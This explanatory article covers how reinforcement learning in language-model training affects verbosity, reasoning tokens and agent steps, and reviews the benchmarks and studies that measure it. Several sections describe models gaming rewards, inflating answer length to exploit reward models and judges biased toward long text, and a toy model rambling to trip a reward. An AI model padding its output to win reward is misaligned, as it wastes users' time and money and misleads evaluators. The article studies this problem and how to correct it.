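# Reinforcement learning, verbosity and token use in language models

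## What are tokens, and where does reinforcement learning enter a model's training?

A large language model is a program that writes text in small units called tokens, choosing each one based on the text before it. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Several further stages, together called post-training, then turn it into a chat assistant or a coding agent. Reinforcement learning is one of these stages. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

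Models trained in this way may give a long reply to a short question, and one programming task may involve hundreds of commands or pages of reasoning that the user never sees. Verbosity is only the length beyond what the request and the reader require, and it is harder to measure than length itself. Whether reinforcement learning increases verbosity depends on which text one counts and what the training rewards.

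### Tokens in one coding request

Language models process text in units called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. As a rule of thumb, a token in English averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. The count varies with the language and with how a model splits text, so the same paragraph can contain more tokens for one model than for another.

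*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows where the tokens of a task go by following one request through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer. The user types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md", the file that introduces a software project. The model's input is those seven words preceded by a good deal of text that Codex adds: general instructions, a description of every tool the model may use, rules about which files it may change, and the name of the working folder.

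The model then writes reasoning tokens, in which it works out what to do, followed by a tool call, a short piece of structured text that tells Codex to run a command. In Bolin's example, the command prints the contents of the README. Codex runs it, appends the result to the record so far, and sends the whole record back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. Here the visible answer is the nine-word message "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." The message doesn't contain the diagram itself, because an agent changes files through tool calls. As Bolin points out, a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits rather than its closing message.

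Codex sends the full history at every step, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the provider can reuse the computation it has already done. Developers call the reused part cached input, and providers usually charge less for it. But total input still grows faster than the number of steps, even if every message stays the same length. Suppose a session opens with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 1,000. The total input is 145,000 tokens after 10 calls and 390,000 after 20, or 2.7 times as much.

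The text a user reads is a poor guide to how much a model wrote, because the model can also write reasoning tokens before its answer and between tool calls. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, a response can contain anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. OpenAI does not show them to the customer, but it bills them as output, and they take up room in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can work with at once. If a developer sets a low cap on output, the model can hit the cap while it is still reasoning, and the customer then pays for a response with no visible text.

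### From imitation to reinforcement

A freshly pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Post-training therefore usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, in which developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and, for agents, the syntax of tool calls. The model presumably also picks up the length of the examples, so training on long answers would tend to make it write long ones. That would happen before any reinforcement learning, so a claim about how reinforcement learning affects length should use the fine-tuned model as its baseline.

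Reinforcement learning comes next. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes its basic step: sample the model's responses to a prompt, give each a numerical score, and adjust the model's parameters so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that sorts dates, and the model writes four versions, one of which passes the tests. That version scores 1 and the others 0. Training makes the version that passed more likely and the three that failed less likely, then moves on to another prompt. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the size of the adjustment depends on how far a response scored above or below the average of its group.

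Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score normally applies to the whole response. If the winning function comes with three paragraphs of needless commentary, training reinforces the commentary too. Training also uses only the model's own samples, so if none of the four versions is short, there is no short version to reinforce. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits all changes, including changes in length.

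The score can come from a reward model, from a check or from a rubric.

A reward model is a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people have marked the one they prefer. Its prediction serves as the score in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Lambert treats as the foundation of later recipes, used roughly 10,000 examples for the model to imitate, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

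A verifiable reward comes from a program rather than a model of human preferences. The program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, or whether code passes its tests, and typically awards 1 or 0. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024, used verifiable rewards in a small last stage of about 10,000 prompts, after training on a million examples to imitate and a million preference pairs. These rewards were central to the training of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which included a long run of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and a final round that combined program checks with reward models.

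Rubric rewards suit tasks that have stated requirements but no single right answer. A grading model marks each answer against a written checklist. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that write research reports, the grader marks each answer from 0 to 4 on every criterion, and the rubric score is the average of these marks, weighted by importance. That score makes up half the total reward, and the rest comes from format, citations and tool use. Other developers turn the marks into a pass or fail.

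Recent models mix all of these. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two specialist versions of one model, one trained mainly for reasoning, coding and other long tasks, and the other for accuracy, safety and helpfulness towards users. Each went through a short imitation stage and then reinforcement learning, and a final stage merged the two. Most of the coding specialist's rewards came from checks, while the other specialist's came from checks, rubrics and reward models. A model like this may well have learned its habits in chat and in code from different rewards, so it is risky to speak of a single effect of reinforcement learning on length.

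### Where length comes in

A reward for completing a task doesn't depend on length unless a developer makes it. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a correct answer that earns the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000. Such a reward pushes length up no more than down, so if answers grow steadily during training, something else must be driving the growth. The paper's claim that the missing length signal inadvertently encourages models to write thousands of tokens therefore seems premature.

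Developers can add a push of their own, known as a length penalty. One of the rewards that Lee and colleagues examine is, leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting,

r = c + 0.3 · c · (1 − ℓ/L)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and L is the maximum allowed. With L set at 4,000, a correct answer with 50 tokens of reasoning earns about 1.30 and one with 2,000 earns 1.15, while a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. A limit on tokens can have a similar effect. When Reflection AI trained Beam, an attempt that used up its token budget ended there and received no reward for correctness.

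Where there is no such term, and apart from chance drift, a change in length has to come from one of three places.

- **The reward is biased.** A reward model or grader may give longer answers higher marks for reasons other than quality. Lambert suggests that long answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, and a reward model trained on those judgments will tend to reproduce the preference. A checklist could have the same effect by another path, since more text has more chances of satisfying an item.
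- **Length and success go together.** If longer working solves more problems, then a check that takes no account of length will still reward it. Clay and colleagues had to deal with a toy version of this. Their model earned its reward if a certain film quotation appeared anywhere in its output, and since a model could raise its chances by "rambling", they added a length penalty.
- **The training objective treats long and short answers differently.** The formula that converts scores into changes to the model has to spread each answer's score over its tokens. Depending on how it does so, it can favour longer or shorter text even when the scores themselves are fair.

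Each of these can also shorten the output, and the same training will do so if shorter attempts at a task tend to succeed more often.

### Three claims that people run together

The complaint that reinforcement learning makes models wordy can mean that visible answers get longer, that reasoning gets longer, or that agents take more steps. Any of these could be true without the others. In the README example, the model might write 5,000 more reasoning tokens and still finish with the same nine words. It might open ten more files with hardly any reasoning about each. Or it might do the same work and end with a page of summary. Only the summary takes up the user's reading time. Extra reasoning and extra steps add expense and delay, and extra steps also lengthen the input, because the model rereads the history at each step.

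Reply length, reasoning length and the number of steps an agent takes probably have different causes as well. A reward model for chat directly scores the text the user reads. A check on the final answer to a mathematics problem does not score the reasoning before it, so the reasoning can grow or shrink. Similarly, the result of a test suite does not depend on how many files the agent opened while writing the program. Evidence that training lengthens reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that it lengthens replies or adds steps.

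### The effort setting

Users can still change a model's token use after training, because many current models have an effort setting for how much work to put into a request. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, lists five levels from low to max. It describes the setting as a signal about behaviour, not a strict budget, so developers who want a hard limit have to set one separately. OpenAI offers a similar range, which on some models goes down to no reasoning.

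A model can learn through reinforcement learning to match its token use to the effort requested. Reflection AI trained Beam to do this by including an effort value in its input and varying that value from one attempt to the next. The value determined the token budget for each attempt, and a length penalty favoured the shorter of two equally correct solutions.

Anthropic says that the effort setting affects all output tokens, whether in reasoning, tool calls or text. At lower levels, a model tends to make fewer tool calls and confirm its work briefly. At higher levels, it may explain its plan first and write more comments in the code. But Anthropic also says on the same page that effort "barely changes" the length of replies on Claude Fable 5.2, and it advises developers to ask for shorter replies in the prompt. A developer who lowers the effort may therefore save many tokens while the user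 reads about as much as before.

The effort setting also complicates comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort by default and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, so a customer who moves from one to the other and leaves the setting at its default compares them at different levels. Choosing the same level for both does not fully solve the problem, because the same level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models. Anthropic warns that this is the case for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

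## How is verbosity measured?

Counting a response's tokens, words or characters measures its length, but not how long it needed to be. Researchers have tried to account for this by writing a shortest adequate answer for comparison, asking people to judge, or correcting for length statistically.

### Counting tokens, words and characters

Token counts depend on a model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. If one model's tokenizer splits a 750-word answer into 1,000 tokens and another's splits it into 1,200, the second model looks 20% wordier for the same text. Developers can change the tokenizer between versions of a model. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reported such a change in version 4.7 of one model and called the new token counting the most critical change for pricing. Comparisons of token counts across such an update partly reflect the new tokenizer.

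Because models split text into tokens differently, the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses two units. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm reports speed in "OpenAI tokens", which come from running every model's text through the same OpenAI tokenizer. Prices generally refer to "native tokens", which come from each model's own tokenizer. The common unit works only for text that the tester can see, so when a provider hides the reasoning, outsiders have to rely on the provider's own count.

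Counting words or characters avoids the problem and works well for visible answers in a single language. It works less well for code, where a word count means little, and for comparisons between languages, since a Chinese sentence has far fewer characters than its English translation.

None of these counts takes account of whether the answer was right. One remedy is to measure the computation a model spends per correct answer, as DatologyAI (2026), in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, did for small models that answer questions about images. Its formula is

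cost per correct answer = 2 · N · n / a

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, n is the average number of output tokens and a is the share of answers that are correct. The product 2N approximates the arithmetic operations needed to produce one token. Qwen3.5-4B wrote 1,284 tokens per response and got 70.4% right, while DatologyAI's own model of the same size wrote about 30 and got 69.1% right. The first therefore spent about 35 times as much computation per correct answer. DatologyAI is promoting its own training data here, but the unit is a sensible one, because it doesn't depend on the tokenizer. It does require a known model size, which many developers keep secret, and questions with checkable answers.

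### Excess over a minimal answer

YapBench, a benchmark published in January 2026, measures verbosity directly on requests that need very little text. For *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote 304 English prompts and gave each a category and a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest response that is still correct and clear.

| Category | Prompts | Example prompt | Minimal sufficient answer |
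|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or nearly empty input | 60 | :):):) | Could you clarify your question? |
| Short factual question | 126 | Who wrote 1984? | George Orwell |
| One-line coding task | 118 | Count lines in file.txt using wc | wc -l file.txt |

The team wrote the minimal answers itself. Reviewers cut each one down until removing anything more would have made it wrong or unclear, and they rewrote or dropped prompts on which they kept disagreeing. The score for one response is

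YapScore = max(0, L − B)

where L is the length of the response in characters, without formatting marks, and B is the length of the minimal answer. One of the paper's worked examples asks for the freezing point of water in Celsius, with "0" as the minimal answer. A response that adds the Fahrenheit value, the standard pressure and a note on impurities runs to 147 characters and scores 146. A response shorter than the minimal answer scores zero, so a model gains nothing by being cryptic.

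For each model, Borisov and colleagues took the median score in each category and averaged the three medians to get its YapIndex. Using medians limits the effect of a few very long answers. They tested 76 models through a commercial service that gives access to many providers. They used no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message) and no earlier conversation. They counted only the visible answer.

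GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest index, at 22.7 characters, and GLM-4.5 had the highest, at 1,427. Among the leading models of late 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 86.8, Claude Opus 4.5 97 and the preview of Gemini 3 Pro 226. The index is an average across categories, and excess length varied widely between them. GPT-5 exceeded the minimal answer by a median of only 8.5 characters on factual questions but by 272.5 on unclear input, where it tended to write at length instead of briefly asking what the user wanted. GPT-4 Turbo's excess was 63 characters on factual questions and 616 on one-line coding tasks.

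Some models appear twice in the results, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning doesn't reliably make the visible answer longer. Switching it on raised GPT-5.2's index only slightly, from 86.8 to 89.8, but halved DeepSeek-V3.2's, from 426 to 215, and tripled Qwen-Plus's, from 267 to 800.

Borisov and colleagues also plotted the index against release date for 57 models and described a mild upward trend. The correlation was 0.21, so release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation between models. A correlation that weak could easily arise by chance in a sample of this size. Scores can also fall quickly between one developer's releases. GLM-4.5 scored 1,427, GLM-4.6 scored 931 and GLM-4.7 scored only 66.

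YapBench is probably the most direct measure of verbosity in visible answers, but all its prompts have a short ideal answer, so it does not measure whether a model writes too much when a user asks for advice or an explanation. The team did not check whether answers were correct, because they considered the prompts easy enough for nearly any assistant. As a result, a short wrong answer would score perfectly. The ideal answer to unclear input is also debatable. Gemini 3 Flash responded to "42" with something like a paragraph about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which some users may enjoy. Chat products also normally have a system prompt that may ask for brevity, so their users may see shorter answers than the testers did.

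### Ratings by people

Open-ended requests usually have no agreed minimal answer, so researchers can instead ask people how much detail a response contains relative to what the prompt asked for. An early example is HelpSteer2, a dataset that NVIDIA published for training reward models (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated responses from 0 to 4 on verbosity, and separately on helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. At least three people rated each response. The published set contains 21,362 responses, with an average length of 1,493 characters and an average verbosity rating of 2.0.

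Raters agreed less about verbosity (0.55) than about helpfulness (0.79), on a statistic where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Both figures overstate how much raters agree, because Wang and colleagues kept the three most consistent ratings for each response and discarded about half of all ratings during quality control. In the first round of collection, agreement on verbosity was only 0.34. One person's opinion that an answer is too wordy is therefore weak evidence, and a study needs several raters per answer.

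The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.06, compared with 0.26 in the earlier HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues concluded that verbosity had less influence on their annotators' view of helpfulness, and they welcomed this because a reward model trained on such ratings is less likely to favour long answers. But verbosity could still matter a lot. If people dislike both too little detail and too much, the two effects can cancel and leave a correlation near zero. The figure also pools responses to thousands of different prompts, so it doesn't show which of two answers to the same prompt people would prefer. And because the annotators lacked programming expertise, the team filtered out prompts that contained code, so the dataset is of little use for studying coding assistants.

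### Taking length out of a comparison

Many chat benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval, the tested model and a fixed baseline model both respond to 805 instructions, and a judge model estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. Judge models tend to rate longer answers higher, so a developer can raise a model's score by making it wordier. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to be concise, and its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, the win rate was 64.3%.

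Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(m beats b on instruction x) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first term is the general difference in quality between the tested model m and the baseline b. The second is the effect of length, where Δ is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions, and φ is how strongly the judge responds to length for this pair of models. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so beyond a certain point extra length has almost no further effect. The last term allows for instructions that are easier or harder for the baseline, with γₓ as the difficulty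 of instruction x.

If the answers were equally long, Δ would be zero and the length term would vanish. Dubois and colleagues therefore delete the term, leave the other fitted values as they are, and average over the instructions:

adjusted win rate = 100 · average over x of logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

Suppose a model's quality term is −0.5, φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The sum is 0.11, which gives a 53% probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Without the length term, the sum is −0.5 and the adjusted probability is 38%. The model seemed slightly better than the baseline only because its answer was longer. If its answer had been one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, the probability with the length term would have been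 25%, and the adjusted probability would still have been 38%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions to be concise or detailed. Dubois and colleagues then compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The correction raised the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement is modest and just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), but it suggests that the judge model favoured length more strongly than human voters did. The open models that had gone through RLHF lost the most places, which is consistent with their developers having exploited the judge's preference.

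The adjusted score also has weaknesses. If a developer cuts off all of a model's weak answers after a few characters, the regression attributes the losses to the answers' short length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's outputs, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the adjusted rate was 25.9%. They then limited how much the length term could explain, which lowered the adjusted rate for the same answers to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the length requested from one model moved its adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%. The paper argues that many requests have no well-defined expected length, and that evaluators should state the desired length in the prompt.

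A simpler correction deducts points for length at a fixed rate. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of replies to 5,000 health conversations, works this way. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a reply loses 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains the same amount for every 500 below. A 3,000-character reply therefore loses about six points, regardless of how complex the question is.

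### Does length control remove useful detail?

Longer answers often contain more information, so a correction for length may also penalize information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* and proposed splitting the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability does not depend on length and covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate from its entropy, a statistical measure of how much new content a text carries. They argue that judges prefer long answers mainly because long answers have more information mass.

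Hu and colleagues tested this by changing one part at a time. Pasting GPT-4's answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate against the ordinary answer fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary answers of about equal entropy. Asking for more detail raised the win rate, and asking for concision lowered it. So the judge in this study, GPT-4, did not reward length as such. But entropy cannot separate relevant information from irrelevant information, so relevance had to be counted as part of desirability. The experiments also do not establish that quality is the sum of the two parts, which is a modelling assumption.

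The team also compared the scores with human votes. Controlling for length moved the scores further from the votes for both concise and detailed answers. People preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the baseline's standard ones 10.8% of the time, while the judge's raw win rate was 16.0% and the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. For detailed answers, the human figure was 61.6%, the raw rate 65.8% and the length-controlled rate 54.1%.

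Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, which changes the reference answer instead of adjusting the score. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each instruction, one for each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. Each tested answer is compared with the reference in its own band. Human and judge win rates then differed by little more than one percentage point. But because the bands are wide, a 50-word answer may be compared with a 190-word one, which could help explain why concise answers still won only about 30% of the time.

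These results do not refute length control, because the two groups estimate different things. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, people voted on answers of unequal length, whereas Dubois and colleagues estimate how people would vote if the lengths were equal. If people chose the detailed answers because they learned more from them, the length correction discounts a real benefit. If they chose them because long answers look thorough, it removes a bias that people share with the judge. Votes alone cannot show which explanation is right, so researchers would need to test whether readers understand or accomplish more with the longer answer.

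In studies of training, AdapAlpaca is most useful for checking how much of an improvement remains once length is matched. Hu and colleagues did this for Tülu 2, an open model, before and after direct preference optimization, a way of training on human preferences without a separate reward model. For the largest version of the model, the average answer grew from 184 to 267 words, and the win rate rose by 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca. For the smallest, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained when length was matched, and some of it was associated with longer answers.

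### Tokens per task and answer style

Artificial Analysis runs models on a suite of nine evaluations, most recently revised in November 2026, and publishes the output tokens each model uses per task. It takes the counts from the providers where they are available. The suite mixes 3,000 factual questions with long agent jobs, including business projects on which a model may take up to 500 turns. The figure is a good guide to how much a model writes across demanding work as a whole, but it says little about the length of a chat reply, because one job with hundreds of commands can use more tokens than many short answers combined.

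The effort setting strongly affects the result. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the model produced 10.3 million output tokens over the suite at low effort and 54.3 million at maximum, so a comparison that omits the setting is close to meaningless. The firm calls the maximum-effort version "fairly concise" because the median for comparable models is 65.4 million. In an earlier snapshot, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the median was 72.6 million. GPT-6 Astra's own figure was the same both times, so a model can gain or lose the label because the median changes, even if its own token count does not.

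Output token counts also exclude the history that an agent rereads at each step. Artificial Analysis includes this history in a separate figure, cost per task, which multiplies input, cached input and output tokens by their prices. This figure rises when a model writes more, but also when a provider raises its prices, so it is not a measure of length.

The firm also scores the style of answers in a benchmark called AA-PersonalityBench. One score covers whether an answer is well structured, is easy to scan and opens with the main point. Another covers filler and generic language. The filler score comes closer to measuring verbosity than a token count does, since filler is text the reader could do without. But it would miss the verbosity of an answer with ten specific, well-written paragraphs when the user needed one.

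### Thinking too long about easy questions

Measures of visible text miss the reasoning a model does before it answers, which can run to a page even when the answer is one word. To test for this, researchers use questions on which reasoning is known to help little. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,327 easy general questions and 133 easy mathematics problems. A typical question is how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres. A language model wrote the general questions, and the researchers kept only those that the model then answered correctly in all eight attempts.

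They score a model by the share of questions it answers correctly with fewer than t reasoning tokens, averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1,000. In effect, a correct answer with n reasoning tokens earns

1 − n/1000

and one with more than 1,000 earns nothing. A correct answer after 200 reasoning tokens is worth 0.8.

A model could get a high score on this part by never reasoning, so the benchmark has a second part with hard problems, where only accuracy counts. To find them, Aggarwal and colleagues looked for tasks on which a small reasoning model beat a much larger non-reasoning model by more than ten percentage points. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two parts' scores, 2ab/(a + b), which stays close to the lower of the two.

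Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without reasoning, shows how the scoring works. With reasoning, it answered 98% of the easy questions correctly but used an average of 1,588 reasoning tokens, which reduced its easy score to 16.3. It solved 47.7% of the hard problems. Without reasoning, it scored 95.8 on the easy part but only 14.0 on the hard part. Its overall scores were almost identical, at 24.3 with reasoning and 24.5 without, because each mode scored poorly on one part. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score of the 33 models, at 71.1. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

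Superficial features of a question affected the amount of reasoning, and this finding may be more lasting. Questions with numerical answers led to more reasoning, even when they asked for simple facts. Each irrelevant option in a multiple-choice question added about 42 reasoning tokens. Neither feature makes a question much harder, so the extra tokens look like waste.

The benchmark counts only text that a model marks as reasoning, so a model that works through a problem in its visible answer gets a reasoning count of zero, however much it writes. The 1,000-token ceiling is also arbitrary, and it means that 1,100 wasted tokens are treated the same as 10,000.

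### Matching the measure to the claim

No single measure suits claims about replies, reasoning and agent steps alike.

| Claim | Suitable measures | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visible answers get longer than they need to be | YapBench for requests with a short ideal answer; several human ratings per answer for open-ended ones | YapBench leaves out explanations and advice; people often disagree about verbosity |
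| Reasoning gets longer than it needs to be | Reasoning tokens on the same problems, together with accuracy; OptimalThinkingBench's easy questions | Reasoning written into the visible answer |
| Agents take more steps than they need to | Model calls and tool calls per completed task | Whether a step was useful, such as a check that happened to find no error |

Artificial Analysis's output tokens per task metric measures how much a model writes in total, but it can't distinguish an agent that takes many short steps from one that takes a few long ones. Length-controlled win rates help show whether a model that became wordier also became better, but they don't measure verbosity itself.

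To attribute a change to reinforcement learning, a researcher would also need to apply the measure to the same model just before and after that stage of training, with the same tokenizer, prompts and effort setting. Public leaderboards rarely allow this because they compare finished products that differ in many other ways.

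## Do rewards based on preferences and checklists lengthen answers?

Several research groups have compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a reward model or a checklist. When the reward did not discourage length, visible answers grew, in one case to about four times their original length. One group removed nearly all of this growth by adjusting the reward, without lowering benchmark scores. But a cruder adjustment in another experiment made the model more confident and less accurate.

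### From a slight preference to a large effect

A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects a reward model's scores with people's choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, the reward model can match that rate only by scoring the longer answer about 0.2 higher.

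Reinforcement learning then raises the average score, subject to a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for what happens if this training reaches its optimum:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability · e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.04, an advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^5, or about 148. If the model was equally likely to write either answer before training, it would now write the longer one more than 99% of the time. Actual training normally stops short of this optimum. Still, the calculation shows how a 55–45 split among raters can become a near-constant habit in the model.

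### Rewarding length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in detail in *A Long Way to Go*. They took supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 7B and trained them with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human raters' choices between answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on answers to technical questions. RLCD is synthetic, with a model writing one answer to each prompt when instructed to be helpful and another when instructed to be unhelpful.

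| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates compare each trained model with its own starting point on 500 prompts. The judges were language models that simulate human annotators, so the figures do not come from human judgments.

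To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. If the model had learned to write better answers of a given length, rewards should have risen within the bands. On WebGPT, only about 2% of the gain remained after this comparison, though that figure is unreliable because few bands contained answers from both before and after training. When the team tripled the penalty for diverging from the starting model, which held answers to about 120 tokens, the share rose to only 15%. On Stack, more than half of the gain remained, partly because answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

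The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

r = 1 − |ℓ/L − 1|

where ℓ is the answer's length in tokens and L is a target, set at 156 for WebGPT. An answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5 and one of 156 earns 1, whatever they contain. Models trained on this formula beat their starting point about as often as models trained with the real reward model.

The results suggest that the judges did not reward length alone. On WebGPT, the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens. Sampling eight answers from the untrained model and keeping the longest gave an average of 141 tokens, but a win rate of 48%. So training on length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages repetitive padding, so the model reaches the target length by writing more descriptively. Consistent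 with this, removing the penalty made RLCD answers longer (163 tokens instead of 98) but cut the win rate from 64% to 51%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the reward models, which did no better than a formula, than evidence that judges care only about length.

The reward models also exaggerated a weak link between preference and length in their data. In all three datasets, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one, yet the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Rebalancing the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The original model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, the same rebalancing left the correlation at 0.62, so balancing the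 data does not always remove a reward model's preference for longer answers.

Changes to the training procedure sometimes helped. Rescaling the rewards cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges rated them about equal to those from ordinary PPO, so most of the added length there was apparently unnecessary. On RLCD, the same change saved 12 tokens, and the judges preferred ordinary PPO 59% of the time. No intervention that allowed training to succeed brought answers back to their original length.

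### Do newer reward models still favour length?

The 2023 result came from small models and weak reward models, and developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from their training data, so the result may no longer hold.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, used GRPO to train the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on prompts from a collection of human chat comparisons, with a strong recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Both models ran without separate reasoning, so the token counts refer to visible answers. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, the larger model's score rose from 77.2 to 90.6, while its average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The smaller model's average answer grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens.

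Longer answers did not always score higher. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. The drop could be due to a score that corrects for length or a judge that penalizes padding.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) seem at first to contradict this. They tested five reward models, including the one that Li and colleagues used, on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer of about 477 words. They checked how often the reward models scored each correct version above the wrong answer. If length had no influence, the rate should be the same for both correct versions.

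| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Verbose correct answer beats wrong one | Correlation between score and length, same chat prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.168 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.088 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.065 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.061 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.134 |

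The older DeBERTa model shows the classic bias toward long answers. It did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, and its 83.7% on verbose answers does not show skill in mathematics, since scoring the longer text higher would produce the same result. All four newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B dropped 25 percentage points and scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one 44% of the time. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Clumsy rewriting may also have lowered some scores, since an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the verbose versions under instructions to at least double the length.

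A reward model can give padded mathematics answers lower scores and still give longer chat answers higher ones. The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which each reward model scored 64 answers to the same chat prompt. Scores correlated positively with length for three of the four newer models. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model in the Qwen3 experiment, the correlation was 0.134 on chat prompts but only 0.022 on mathematics problems.

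That probably explains how training against this reward model could double the length of chat answers. The correlation of 0.134 describes ordinary samples, but training keeps pushing towards whatever scores highest, so even a weak correlation can have a large effect. Some of the added text may also have been useful and deserved the higher reward. The correction that Li and colleagues tested helps show how much of the growth was necessary.

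### Scaling the reward by length

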